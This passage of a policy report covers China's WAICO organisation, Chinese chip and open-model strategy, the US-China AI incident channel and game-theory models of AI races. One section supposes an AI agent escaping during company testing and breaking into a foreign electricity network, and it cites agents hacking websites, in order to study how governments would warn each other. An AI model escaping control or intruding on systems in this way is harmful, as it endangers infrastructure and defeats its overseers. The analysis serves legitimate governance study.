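None of these purposes and functions refers to superintelligence, capability thresholds, inspections or limits on training. The promise to address risks together is broad enough to include loss of control, but SESEC lists WAICO's priorities as capacity building, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. According to the state news agency, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said at a November briefing that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the global South. WAICO is therefore mainly a body for access, standards and development aid. Joint work on open-source AI could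 become a modest form of joint development, but WAICO's members have not agreed to build a frontier model together.

The conference that opened the next day focused more on frontier AI. BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026) reproduces Xi's speech and the chair's statement. Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, and for constant improvement of measures "to forestall loss of control". The chair's statement warns that frontier models could threaten banks, power grids and telecommunications. It urges leading companies to proceed "with prudence", and calls for clear limits on what AI agents may decide and records of what they do. The requests are sensible, but the statement doesn't specify who would check that Alibaba or DeepSeek had followed them.

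Xi's offers to developing countries were more concrete. Over five years, China will provide 5,000 places on training courses and seminars, set up AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. The training places come to about 1,000 a year, or fewer than eight for each country in the Group of 77, which could help a small ministry but won't make a country an AI developer.

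### Votes and money

A Council of all the members makes WAICO's decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a proposal needs support from two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. If all 38 signatories ratified the agreement, 26 would have to be present, and 18 could then pass a proposal. China would have no formal veto, whereas it has one in the UN Security Council and would have one under the treaty that MIRI drafted.

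Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually produce legally binding rules without a new treaty. That seems optimistic, because WAICO's listed functions are to coordinate and promote, and a member that disliked a rule could leave with a year's notice.

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which puts countries into classes. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift doesn't distort its aims. China and its companies could therefore pay for much of the work while poorer members contribute little.

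China may gain more influence through money than through votes. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that WAICO doesn't need formal authority to shape how countries use AI. A ministry whose staff trained on Chinese systems and whose suppliers follow Chinese standards would find it expensive to switch later. American officials hope that their "full stack" exports will have the same effect.

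### Who has joined, and how far it has got

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to a report on the Beijing news site Qianlong. SESEC lists the 37 members at that point:

| Region | Members |
|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
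| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Europe | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

No member of the G7 or the European Union had joined. The 37 countries have nearly half the world's territory and population, according to a Chinese estimate cited by SESEC, though China accounts for much of that population. China is the only member with companies near the frontier of AI, so WAICO has no direct authority over the leading American developers.

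Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa belong to WAICO and also signed the Finnish-Norwegian call at its launch. They evidently don't think they have to choose between the two. Joining WAICO may bring them training and technology, while the call gives them some say on frontier safety, and neither requires much of them.

By early November the number of founding members had reached 38. The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, and the Russian state broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed Russia's acceptance. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, reports that both the agreement and the Russian decree took effect on 26 November. The date is less certain for the agreement, because the site does not name a third country that had ratified it.

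On 3 November an official of China's planning agency said the government was still making WAICO operational, according to the financial news outlet Yicai. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports a "first summit" in Beijing, which may have been a preparatory meeting. The Iranian delegates asked for an ethics department and for affordable access to computing power and models. China would struggle to provide that access on a large scale, since its own developers are short of chips.

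In November China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, citing the South China Morning Post, adds that observers see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for AI and chips. Beijing risked little with the invitation, because Washington had already rejected global governance of AI and was unlikely to accept it from an organisation in Shanghai.

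### Why Beijing backs the UN but did not sign the September call

China does not appear to have publicly explained why it didn't sign the Finnish-Norwegian call, but its officials have given general reasons for preferring the UN. Xi wants "true multilateralism", in which the UN has an important role and developing countries get help to catch up. He also objects to "overstretching the national security concept" and to putting one country's security above that of others. A November commentary in the state-run *Economic Daily* complained that developing countries were badly under-represented and that AI governance had become fragmented.

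These reasons explain China's support for the UN better than they explain its absence from the call. Stubb and Støre also appealed to UN members, and nearly half of their first signatories were outside Europe. The complaint about fragmentation also applies to WAICO, which is another institution outside the UN. Beijing responds that WAICO supports the UN's work.

Analysts suggest less generous motives. SESEC sees WAICO as the result of years of effort to shape an alternative system of governance instead of accepting existing rules. In an analysis by CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, contributors describe it as a competitor for influence and a way to normalise Beijing's alternative to human-rights-based AI governance, though one judges China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful". Magliveras cites a suggestion by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think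 tank, that China will use WAICO's work to influence discussions at the UN.

If these analysts are right, signing the call would have helped two European governments build a rival to an organisation China had founded two months earlier. Verification is probably another obstacle, because evaluators with real access to Chinese laboratories could report on secret work. A capability threshold might also stop Chinese developers before they had caught up. At the UN, China has a veto and can usually count on many friendly votes in the General Assembly. These are inferences from China's interests that no Chinese official has confirmed.

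### "AI Plus" and the money behind it

China's central domestic policy is "AI Plus", which aims to spread the use of AI throughout the economy. It covers scientific research, industry, consumer products, public services, government and international cooperation. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for new AI devices and agents to reach over 70 per cent use by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. These targets measure use, so China could meet them with models that are some way behind the best.

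Xi linked AI Plus to the five-year plan that began in 2026. Xinhua values China's core AI industries at over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025 and counts more than 6,200 AI companies. Most of those companies do not train frontier models.

The state also invests directly. In May 2024 it created the third phase of its national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $50 billion), and in January 2025 it added a fund of about 60 billion yuan for AI. Local governments subsidise computing time and electricity, so total public support is larger than the national funds. Alibaba, a private company, promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years.

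These sums are large by European standards, but the four largest American AI companies planned to spend about 14 times the whole chip fund on infrastructure in 2026 alone. Part of China's money goes to a different problem, since China has to learn to make the chips that American companies can buy.

### The drive for Chinese chips

Before the United States restricted advanced chip sales in October 2022, Chinese developers mostly bought from Nvidia and had little reason to adapt their software to Chinese chips. The controls gave them a reason, and turned self-sufficiency from an industrial ambition into a matter of security. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

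Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Estimates of its output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though he had some interest in showing that the controls worked. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025.

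A 910C performs about four-fifths as many calculations a second as an H100, so if Huawei met its target, a year's production would equal about 480,000 H100s. Smugglers had brought more than that into China by the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's central estimate. Huawei's production would add about a quarter to the compute China had then, so it could help a good deal without coming close to replacing foreign supply.

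Manufacturing is the main constraint. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes many of Huawei's chips, can't buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines because the Dutch government doesn't allow their export to China. It has to use older machines that need more steps and waste more chips. China also has trouble making enough of the fast memory that AI chips require.

Tighter American chip controls slow Chinese laboratories now, but they also strengthen Beijing's case for paying whatever it costs to do without American chips later. When Washington allowed sales of some Nvidia chips, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from relying on them. But Moonshot feared delays under the November rule, which shows that Chinese chips could not yet replace foreign ones.

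### Why Chinese companies give models away

Publishing open-weight models, which anyone can download, suits companies that have good researchers and too few chips. Customers run the models on their own servers, so the developer doesn't need more chips to serve each new user. Foreign companies that would not send confidential data to China can still run a Chinese model in their own country. The developer earns less from each user, but gains a reputation and can sell cloud services or support.

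The strategy also helps Chinese diplomacy. Yicai reported that Wang Ruomeng, a planning official, said in November that China would promote open-source AI and encourage countries to build systems suited to their own cultures and needs. The June US order on Anthropic's models made a model that no one could withdraw look more attractive. Such a model doesn't make a country fully independent, because the country still needs chips to run it and may need China for the next version.

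The government has not promised that companies will always publish their weights. In the statement from Shanghai, the chair supported open source but also asked countries to "respect the independent choices of enterprises". A Chinese company that took the lead might keep its best model private, as most American companies do.

Publishing models is also hard to reconcile with Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control, since no one can recall a published model. Chinese models are weak at cyberattacks, which makes publishing them less dangerous for now, but Beijing would face a harder choice once they caught up.

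### Military use

WAICO covers only civilian AI, so it doesn't limit how China's armed forces use the technology. China's 2019 defence white paper predicted that "intelligent" warfare was coming, and the army has since worked on AI for drones, intelligence analysis and command. The government's policy of military-civil fusion encourages companies and universities to share useful technology with the armed forces. American officials cite this policy to justify their chip controls, since the army might end up using a chip sold to a Chinese company.

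The borrowing extends beyond Chinese companies. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, to process military intelligence. This shows interest in the technology, but it is weak evidence that the army has a working system.

Military uses like these don't require superintelligence. A model that recognises vehicles in drone footage can be small and cheap. But the army, like the American armed forces, has good reasons to oppose inspections of shared data centres.

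### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Specialists disagree about what China is trying to achieve. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue that China takes AGI seriously and pursues it by several routes, including brain-inspired research. Former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology researcher Selina Xu argued in 2025 that China was more interested in using existing AI throughout its economy than in reaching AGI first.

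Company heads provide the best evidence for a race. Liang has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a beginning and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Such statements can attract investors and researchers, so they don't prove there is a plan. But DeepSeek and Alibaba also train models that compete with the best American ones, which they wouldn't need to do if they only wanted to automate factories.

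China's leaders talk mostly about applying AI. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. In Shanghai he spoke of AI moving "from the digital world into the physical world" and of upgrading traditional industries. The AI Plus targets and the help China offers through WAICO are consistent with this emphasis. However, China's leaders also want the country to master the basic technology, and a government that wanted to reach superintelligence first would have good reason not to announce it.

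In Beijing in March 2024, the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award for computer science, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, joined Bengio and other foreign researchers in proposing "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Their statement shows that some Chinese scientists share Western concerns about losing control of AI, but scientists do not set Chinese policy.

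The two readings can both be right, because companies may be chasing AGI while the state pays mainly for useful applications. The government's handling of chips is better evidence than its speeches. A state that believed the first country to reach superintelligence would win everything would probably put its scarce chips into one or two projects and stop them from publishing their models. China has left its chips spread among many competing companies, which publish most of their best work. For now, this favours the economic reading.

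But the chip shortage makes the evidence hard to interpret. A country that wanted to race but couldn't would also publish cheap models, concentrate on applications and invest heavily in its own factories. If China had enough chips to match the American companies, its choice between larger training runs and wider use would be much better evidence of its aims.

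## The United States and China: an incident channel and talk of guardrails

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on the technology. They can warn each other about accidents without understanding each other's aims. The channel and the dialogue are both ways to exchange information, which is the least demanding level of coordination, and neither restricts what a company in either country may build.

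### From Geneva to Beijing

U.S. and Chinese government officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, likens the meeting to "setting up the table". Each government published its own account, and the newsletter's *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* found very limited consensus and no agreement in the Chinese one.

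That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House statement quoted in Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*. This written commitment is narrow. It doesn't cover the systems that tell a president whether an attack is under way, so a human could still make the final decision based on an AI's mistake. It also gives neither country a way to check whether the other is complying.

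Official dialogue on AI then lapsed for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls the gap remarkable, given how fast the technology was advancing. Specialists from both countries kept meeting unofficially. In one round, described in Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*, they compared what each side means by "loss of control" and worked through hypothetical crises. They couldn't make commitments for their governments, but officials who have to define an AI incident could start from their work.

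After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors (Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026)). China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The White House had published a fact sheet on the visit two days earlier. The detailed summary in Telegraph India's *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump's China visit highlights Iran deal* covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. At that stage, the two governments seem to have announced the dialogue only through a written Chinese statement and a spoken American one.

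### Washington, September 2026

Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, met in New York on 20 September, shortly before Xi's state visit. They agreed to keep talking and discussed an American proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before Xi arrived, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". Trump added that China took the same position. The article also reports that Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

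Each government then published its own account of the summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical on the main points. Both record a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and an agreement to establish a bilateral channel for incidents. The Chinese call the dialogue the AI Dialogue, and the Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using "super intelligence" simply as their government's name for AI.

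The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry was cooler, saying it respected and attached importance to his choice of words, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), and the Chinese text kept "AI". The disagreement is harmless, but it shows how two governments can leave the same talks with different ideas of what they agreed. A dispute over what counts as an incident would matter much more, and neither text defines the term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

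Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue was fine but "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could lead to common testing, the next degree of coordination, but the two governments could also share methods while keeping their results secret.

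Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the Chinese account, in which Xi said the countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks. The White House had not yet published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

Trump and Bessent made more striking claims in spoken remarks the next day. Trump mentioned "joint guardrails", which he had been reluctant to add in September, and KJZZ found no details about them. Bessent told the television channel CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

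That would be much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a joint declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" (Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026)), so the leaders could put a principle in writing when they wanted to.

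Bessent's version also leaves the difficult words undefined. A country might consider a drone strike minor when the country it hits considers it major. "Involved" could describe an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Neither country could easily detect such reliance in the other's armed forces.

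| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | "Super Intelligence Dialogue", next exchange by November | "AI Dialogue", next exchange in November | Both governments in writing |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish it | Agreed to establish it | Both governments in writing, with no definition of an incident |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders will use it | China respects Trump's choice | The accounts differ |
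| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent expects it | General call for more communication on AI safety | One official's plan |
| Humans in major military decisions | Bessent says the leaders agreed | AI should always stay under human control | One official's spoken report |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump says the leaders agreed | General call for coordination on AI risks | No details |

### Is the channel open?

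There is no good evidence that the incident channel is working. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it. VOA pointed out a few days later that he had not said whether it was working, and neither government appears to have announced since then that it is.

United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next dialogue was due on 27 November and that teams under He and Bessent were arranging it through the two countries' existing trade talks. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or settled how the channel would operate.

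Trump and Xi are likely to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could open the channel there, but neither government seems to have made that a goal of the meeting. Chips may take up much of the preparation. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says she thinks Chinese officials need to "negotiate night and day" before Miami to stop further export controls. The G20 itself is unlikely to make progress on governing AI, because the United States, which hosts the summit, has asked the group not to do so.

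### How a warning would work

Suppose an AI agent escapes while an American company is testing it and enters the control network of a Chinese electricity supplier. After OpenAI's agents hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him calling a hotline "a step in the right direction".

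The company might notice the attack first, from the agent's records. For the channel to work, it would have to tell the US government, which nothing in the September texts requires it to do. An American official would then contact a Chinese counterpart. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in the same article, says "who sits at each end" is one of the real questions. Bessent and He are economic officials, but an electricity supplier under attack would probably turn to the security services. If the alarm reached the army before a message sent to the vice-premier's office was passed on to it, the warning would come too late. Each side would need people on duty at all hours who could reach those running its cyber defences.

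China might also notice the intrusion first and ask whether the intruder was American. The US government might not know and would have to ask several companies. If it said in the meantime that it was looking into the matter, it would be giving the same answer a guilty government would give.

**What to disclose.** A useful warning would include when the agent got in, which network addresses and accounts it was using, what its instructions were and how to stop it. Chinese officials would also want to know which software flaw it had exploited, since other agents could use the same one. But American officials might want to withhold that, because American systems might have the same flaw or American intelligence might be exploiting it elsewhere. The agent's records would also reveal much about an unreleased model, so American officials would be tempted to say only that there had been an accident.

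China might not believe that short message. It is the least convincing one, because a government that had ordered the attack would send it too. An accidental intruder can copy files or damage equipment as easily as a deliberate one. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that mistrust between major powers makes it easy to mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation. Chinese officials might even suspect that the message was a trick to see which systems they would rush to protect.

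Washington could make its story more believable by calling before the victim noticed anything and by revealing the flaw. It could also announce when it would shut the agent down, so that the Chinese could watch the activity stop. An attacker could do the same, but it would lose its access and a valuable secret.

An attack using a Chinese model could come from anywhere, because most Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Beijing might truthfully deny involvement and be unable to switch the model off. Bessent has complained of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, so a call about such an attack may come sooner than one about an escaped agent. The two countries would then need to share evidence about a third party, which is more like police work than exchanging messages over a hotline.

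### What the Cold War agreements offer

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 because messages had taken hours to get through during the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline was actually a teleprinter, and written messages left less room for mistranslation than speech.

The hotline helped during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that he was sending aircraft to investigate. The Soviet leaders could otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. They could also partly check his message, because Soviet ships were following the American fleet. Someone warned about an AI agent sees only traces in a computer network, which are easier to fake than the movements of an aircraft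 carrier.

Later agreements supplemented the hotline. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war, so officials knew when to call. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, they agreed on how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other, and officers from the two navies met every year to review what had gone wrong, which made dangerous encounters less likely.

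So far the United States and China have agreed only to the equivalent of the 1963 hotline. They could add a duty to report incidents once they have defined what counts as one. An AI version of the 1972 naval agreement might require developers to keep agents under test off the open internet, or to block them from hospitals and power grids. Officials from both countries could then review the year's accidents together. These rules would apply to private companies rather than navies, so each government would have to be willing to regulate its own developers.

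The United States and China also have a poor record of using such lines with each other. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. This work may be as important as the AI channel, because an intrusion that looks like an attack would soon become a military matter.

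### Why both governments accepted it

The channel requires very little of either government. Neither has to let inspectors into its data centres or give other countries a vote, and either can stay silent. The channel is also worth having even if one side sometimes cheats. A warning about one escaped agent is useful even from a government that has concealed another, whereas a cap on training protects no one if a rival secretly breaks it.

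Talking also has benefits apart from safety. Former American officials argue that dialogue gives Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials presumably hope to learn as much about the United States.

Each side can also tell its public that it entered the talks from a position of strength. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead leaves him freer to approve discussions. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators argued the opposite, that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. The American lead in chips and models makes Chan's explanation more plausible.

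#### The chip dispute

The dialogue has continued while the dispute over chips has worsened. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted Chinese access to American chips in data centres abroad. Bessent runs the AI dialogue for the United States, and his department helped draft that rule, one of the controls China most resents. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. According to CNA, neither Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips.

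Bessent sees no contradiction. He said after the trip that America's "shield" against foreign AI was its laboratories' lead, which depends on having the best chips (Infobae's *Donald Trump y Xi Jinping acordaron mantener el control humano* (2026)). The H200 would remain the most advanced chip China could buy. China was ordering few H200s, and Nvidia had just said it had stopped shipping that family of chips there.

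Keeping safety separate from trade makes sense because a warning system is most valuable when relations are bad. But the separation isn't complete if the two countries prepare the dialogue through their trade talks. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military talks and suspended climate talks. It could also cancel or suspend the AI dialogue to punish Washington for the next chip rule.

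#### What might follow

Few specialists expect the channel to lead to limits on AI soon. Chan calls a grand bargain or an arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, argues for the more modest goal of making talks a habit before a crisis comes. Xiao similarly favours practical cooperation alongside competition, without waiting for the two countries to trust each other.

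A habit of talking has some value because officials who already know each other are more likely to answer a call and believe what they hear. But that habit requires regular meetings, and the Geneva talks ended after one. Trump and Xi have at least agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, in which their officials could define what counts as an incident and who must report it.

Joint guardrails that bind American companies would be harder to deliver than a hotline, because Trump might need Congress to pass a law. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that Trump now has less room to keep his promises. The new majority may not oppose guardrails themselves. One Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But members who want stricter rules for American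 companies may also want stricter chip controls on China, which would make Beijing less willing to agree to joint guardrails.

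## What models of a technology race say about cooperation

Any guardrails that Washington and Beijing agreed on would last only as long as each government thought it was better off keeping them. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show when that would be true. In most models of an AI race, two states each choose whether to hold back or to race, building as fast as possible and skimping on safety. The states keep separate programmes, so mutual restraint in these models resembles an agreement on limits rather than joint development.

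### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two states could each develop a very powerful AI. A state that wins alone gets 100 and the loser gets 10. If both hold back, they share the benefits and get 60 each. If there is a disaster, both get −100. If both race and there is no disaster, each has an even chance of winning, so the race is worth 55 to each on average.

Suppose that mutual restraint is safe, that the risk of disaster is 5 per cent if one state races, and that it is 10 per cent if both do. The payoffs are:

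- racing alone: (0.95 × 100) + (0.05 × −100) = 90
- holding back alone: (0.95 × 10) + (0.05 × −100) = 4.5
- both racing: (0.90 × 55) + (0.10 × −100) = 39.5

If its rival holds back, a state gets 90 by racing and 60 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 39.5 by racing and 4.5 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 39.5 each, although each would get 60 if both held back.

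Now suppose that AI is more dangerous, and the risks are 30 per cent if one state races and 40 per cent if both do:

- racing alone: (0.70 × 100) + (0.30 × −100) = 40
- holding back alone: (0.70 × 10) + (0.30 × −100) = −23
- both racing: (0.60 × 55) + (0.40 × −100) = −7

| | Low risk (5% and 10%) | High risk (30% and 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| One races | 90 for the racer, 4.5 for the other | 40 for the racer, −23 for the other |
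| Both race | 39.5 each | −7 each |

At high risk, a state does best by copying its rival. It gets 60 instead of 40 by holding back when the other holds back, but −7 instead of −23 by racing when the other races. This is an assurance game, and the right choice depends on how likely the other side is to show restraint. If that probability is *q*, holding back pays better when

60*q* − 23(1 − *q*) > 40*q* − 7(1 − *q*)

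which simplifies to 36*q* > 16, or *q* > 4/9. A government that sees at least a 45 per cent chance of restraint on the other side should hold back too.

What inspectors need to achieve depends on the level of risk. At high risk, neither state wants to cheat on a partner that is holding back, so inspectors only have to make each government confident enough of the other's restraint, and a good deal of doubt can remain. At low risk, more confidence doesn't help, because a state gains most from cheating when its partner keeps the agreement. Inspectors would have to make cheating fail. If they caught a secret race early enough for the other state to join it on equal terms, the cheat would end up with 39.5 instead of 90. Cheating would then be worth less than 60 on average if inspectors caught it more than about 59 per cent of the time. Catching it that early would be hard when a few months' lead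 might matter.

### When a dilemma becomes an assurance game

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research institute RAND, give a general rule for telling the two games apart. They define AGI as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, exactly one of two countries develops it. The winner gets *A* and the other country gets *B*. A country that keeps to a normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, less than half, of winning. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

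A country that accelerates against a cautious rival raises its chance of winning from one half to 1 − *x*, so its expected gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that gain exceeds the shared cost *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller they are in an assurance game. With *A* at 100, *B* at 10 and *x* at 0.2, the gain is 27, so restraint can last only if the shared cost is more than 27. Governments could move from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game by becoming more afraid of AI, making victory less valuable or making acceleration less effective.

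Another version of the RAND model has many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Until it does, the countries earn money from ordinary progress, and steady development is easier to sustain if those earnings are high. If a country notices that its rival has cheated, it can also punish the rival by accelerating permanently. If racing is worth more than the danger it adds, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, because less time remains to reward patience. In every version, a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also written for RAND, Root (2026) finds that adding risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

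Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. One of them is Anthony Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for such a ban. They assume that a state that races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and they let one state start ahead. Four situations can result:

- Both states pause whatever the other does, because they fear catastrophe so much.
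- Both would pause if they trusted each other.
- The leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
- Both race.

The formulas calculate how bad losing control would have to be for states to pause. If two evenly matched states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, and each sees no value in the other's victory, both prefer a mutual pause when losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Neither would pause while the other raced unless that ratio reached about 8.9. Between those figures, whether they pause depends on whether each trusts the other to pause too. If the states are less sure that superintelligence can be built, the figures fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is less likely to succeed.

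A laggard is harder to persuade to pause than a leader. If the leader has a 73 per cent chance of winning, it prefers a mutual pause once the harm assigned to loss of control reaches 0.4, but the laggard prefers one only once that figure reaches 2.8. On these assumptions China, as the laggard, would need to fear loss of control much more than the United States before it preferred a pause, unless an agreement gave it something else, as MIRI's draft would with chips.

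Roussel and colleagues think fear is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and Trump's views have changed since then, so it is hard to see a steady trend among the people who would make the decision.

### Racing to the precipice

States can usually take some safety precautions without taking all of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this by letting competing teams, which could be companies or countries, choose how careful to be. Most later work builds on this model.

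Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions matter. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

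When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, which matters more when enmity is high and µ is small. But it also runs a greater risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). If that formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety.

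More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because a team with many rivals would probably have lost anyway and so has less to lose by taking risks. More enmity between teams also increases the danger, because it makes losing worse.

When teams know everyone's capability, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. If the runner-up is close behind, the leader has to drop most of its precautions to stay ahead. The formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2, which means that teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice the most a team could gain by abandoning safety.

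| Teams and enmity | No one knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
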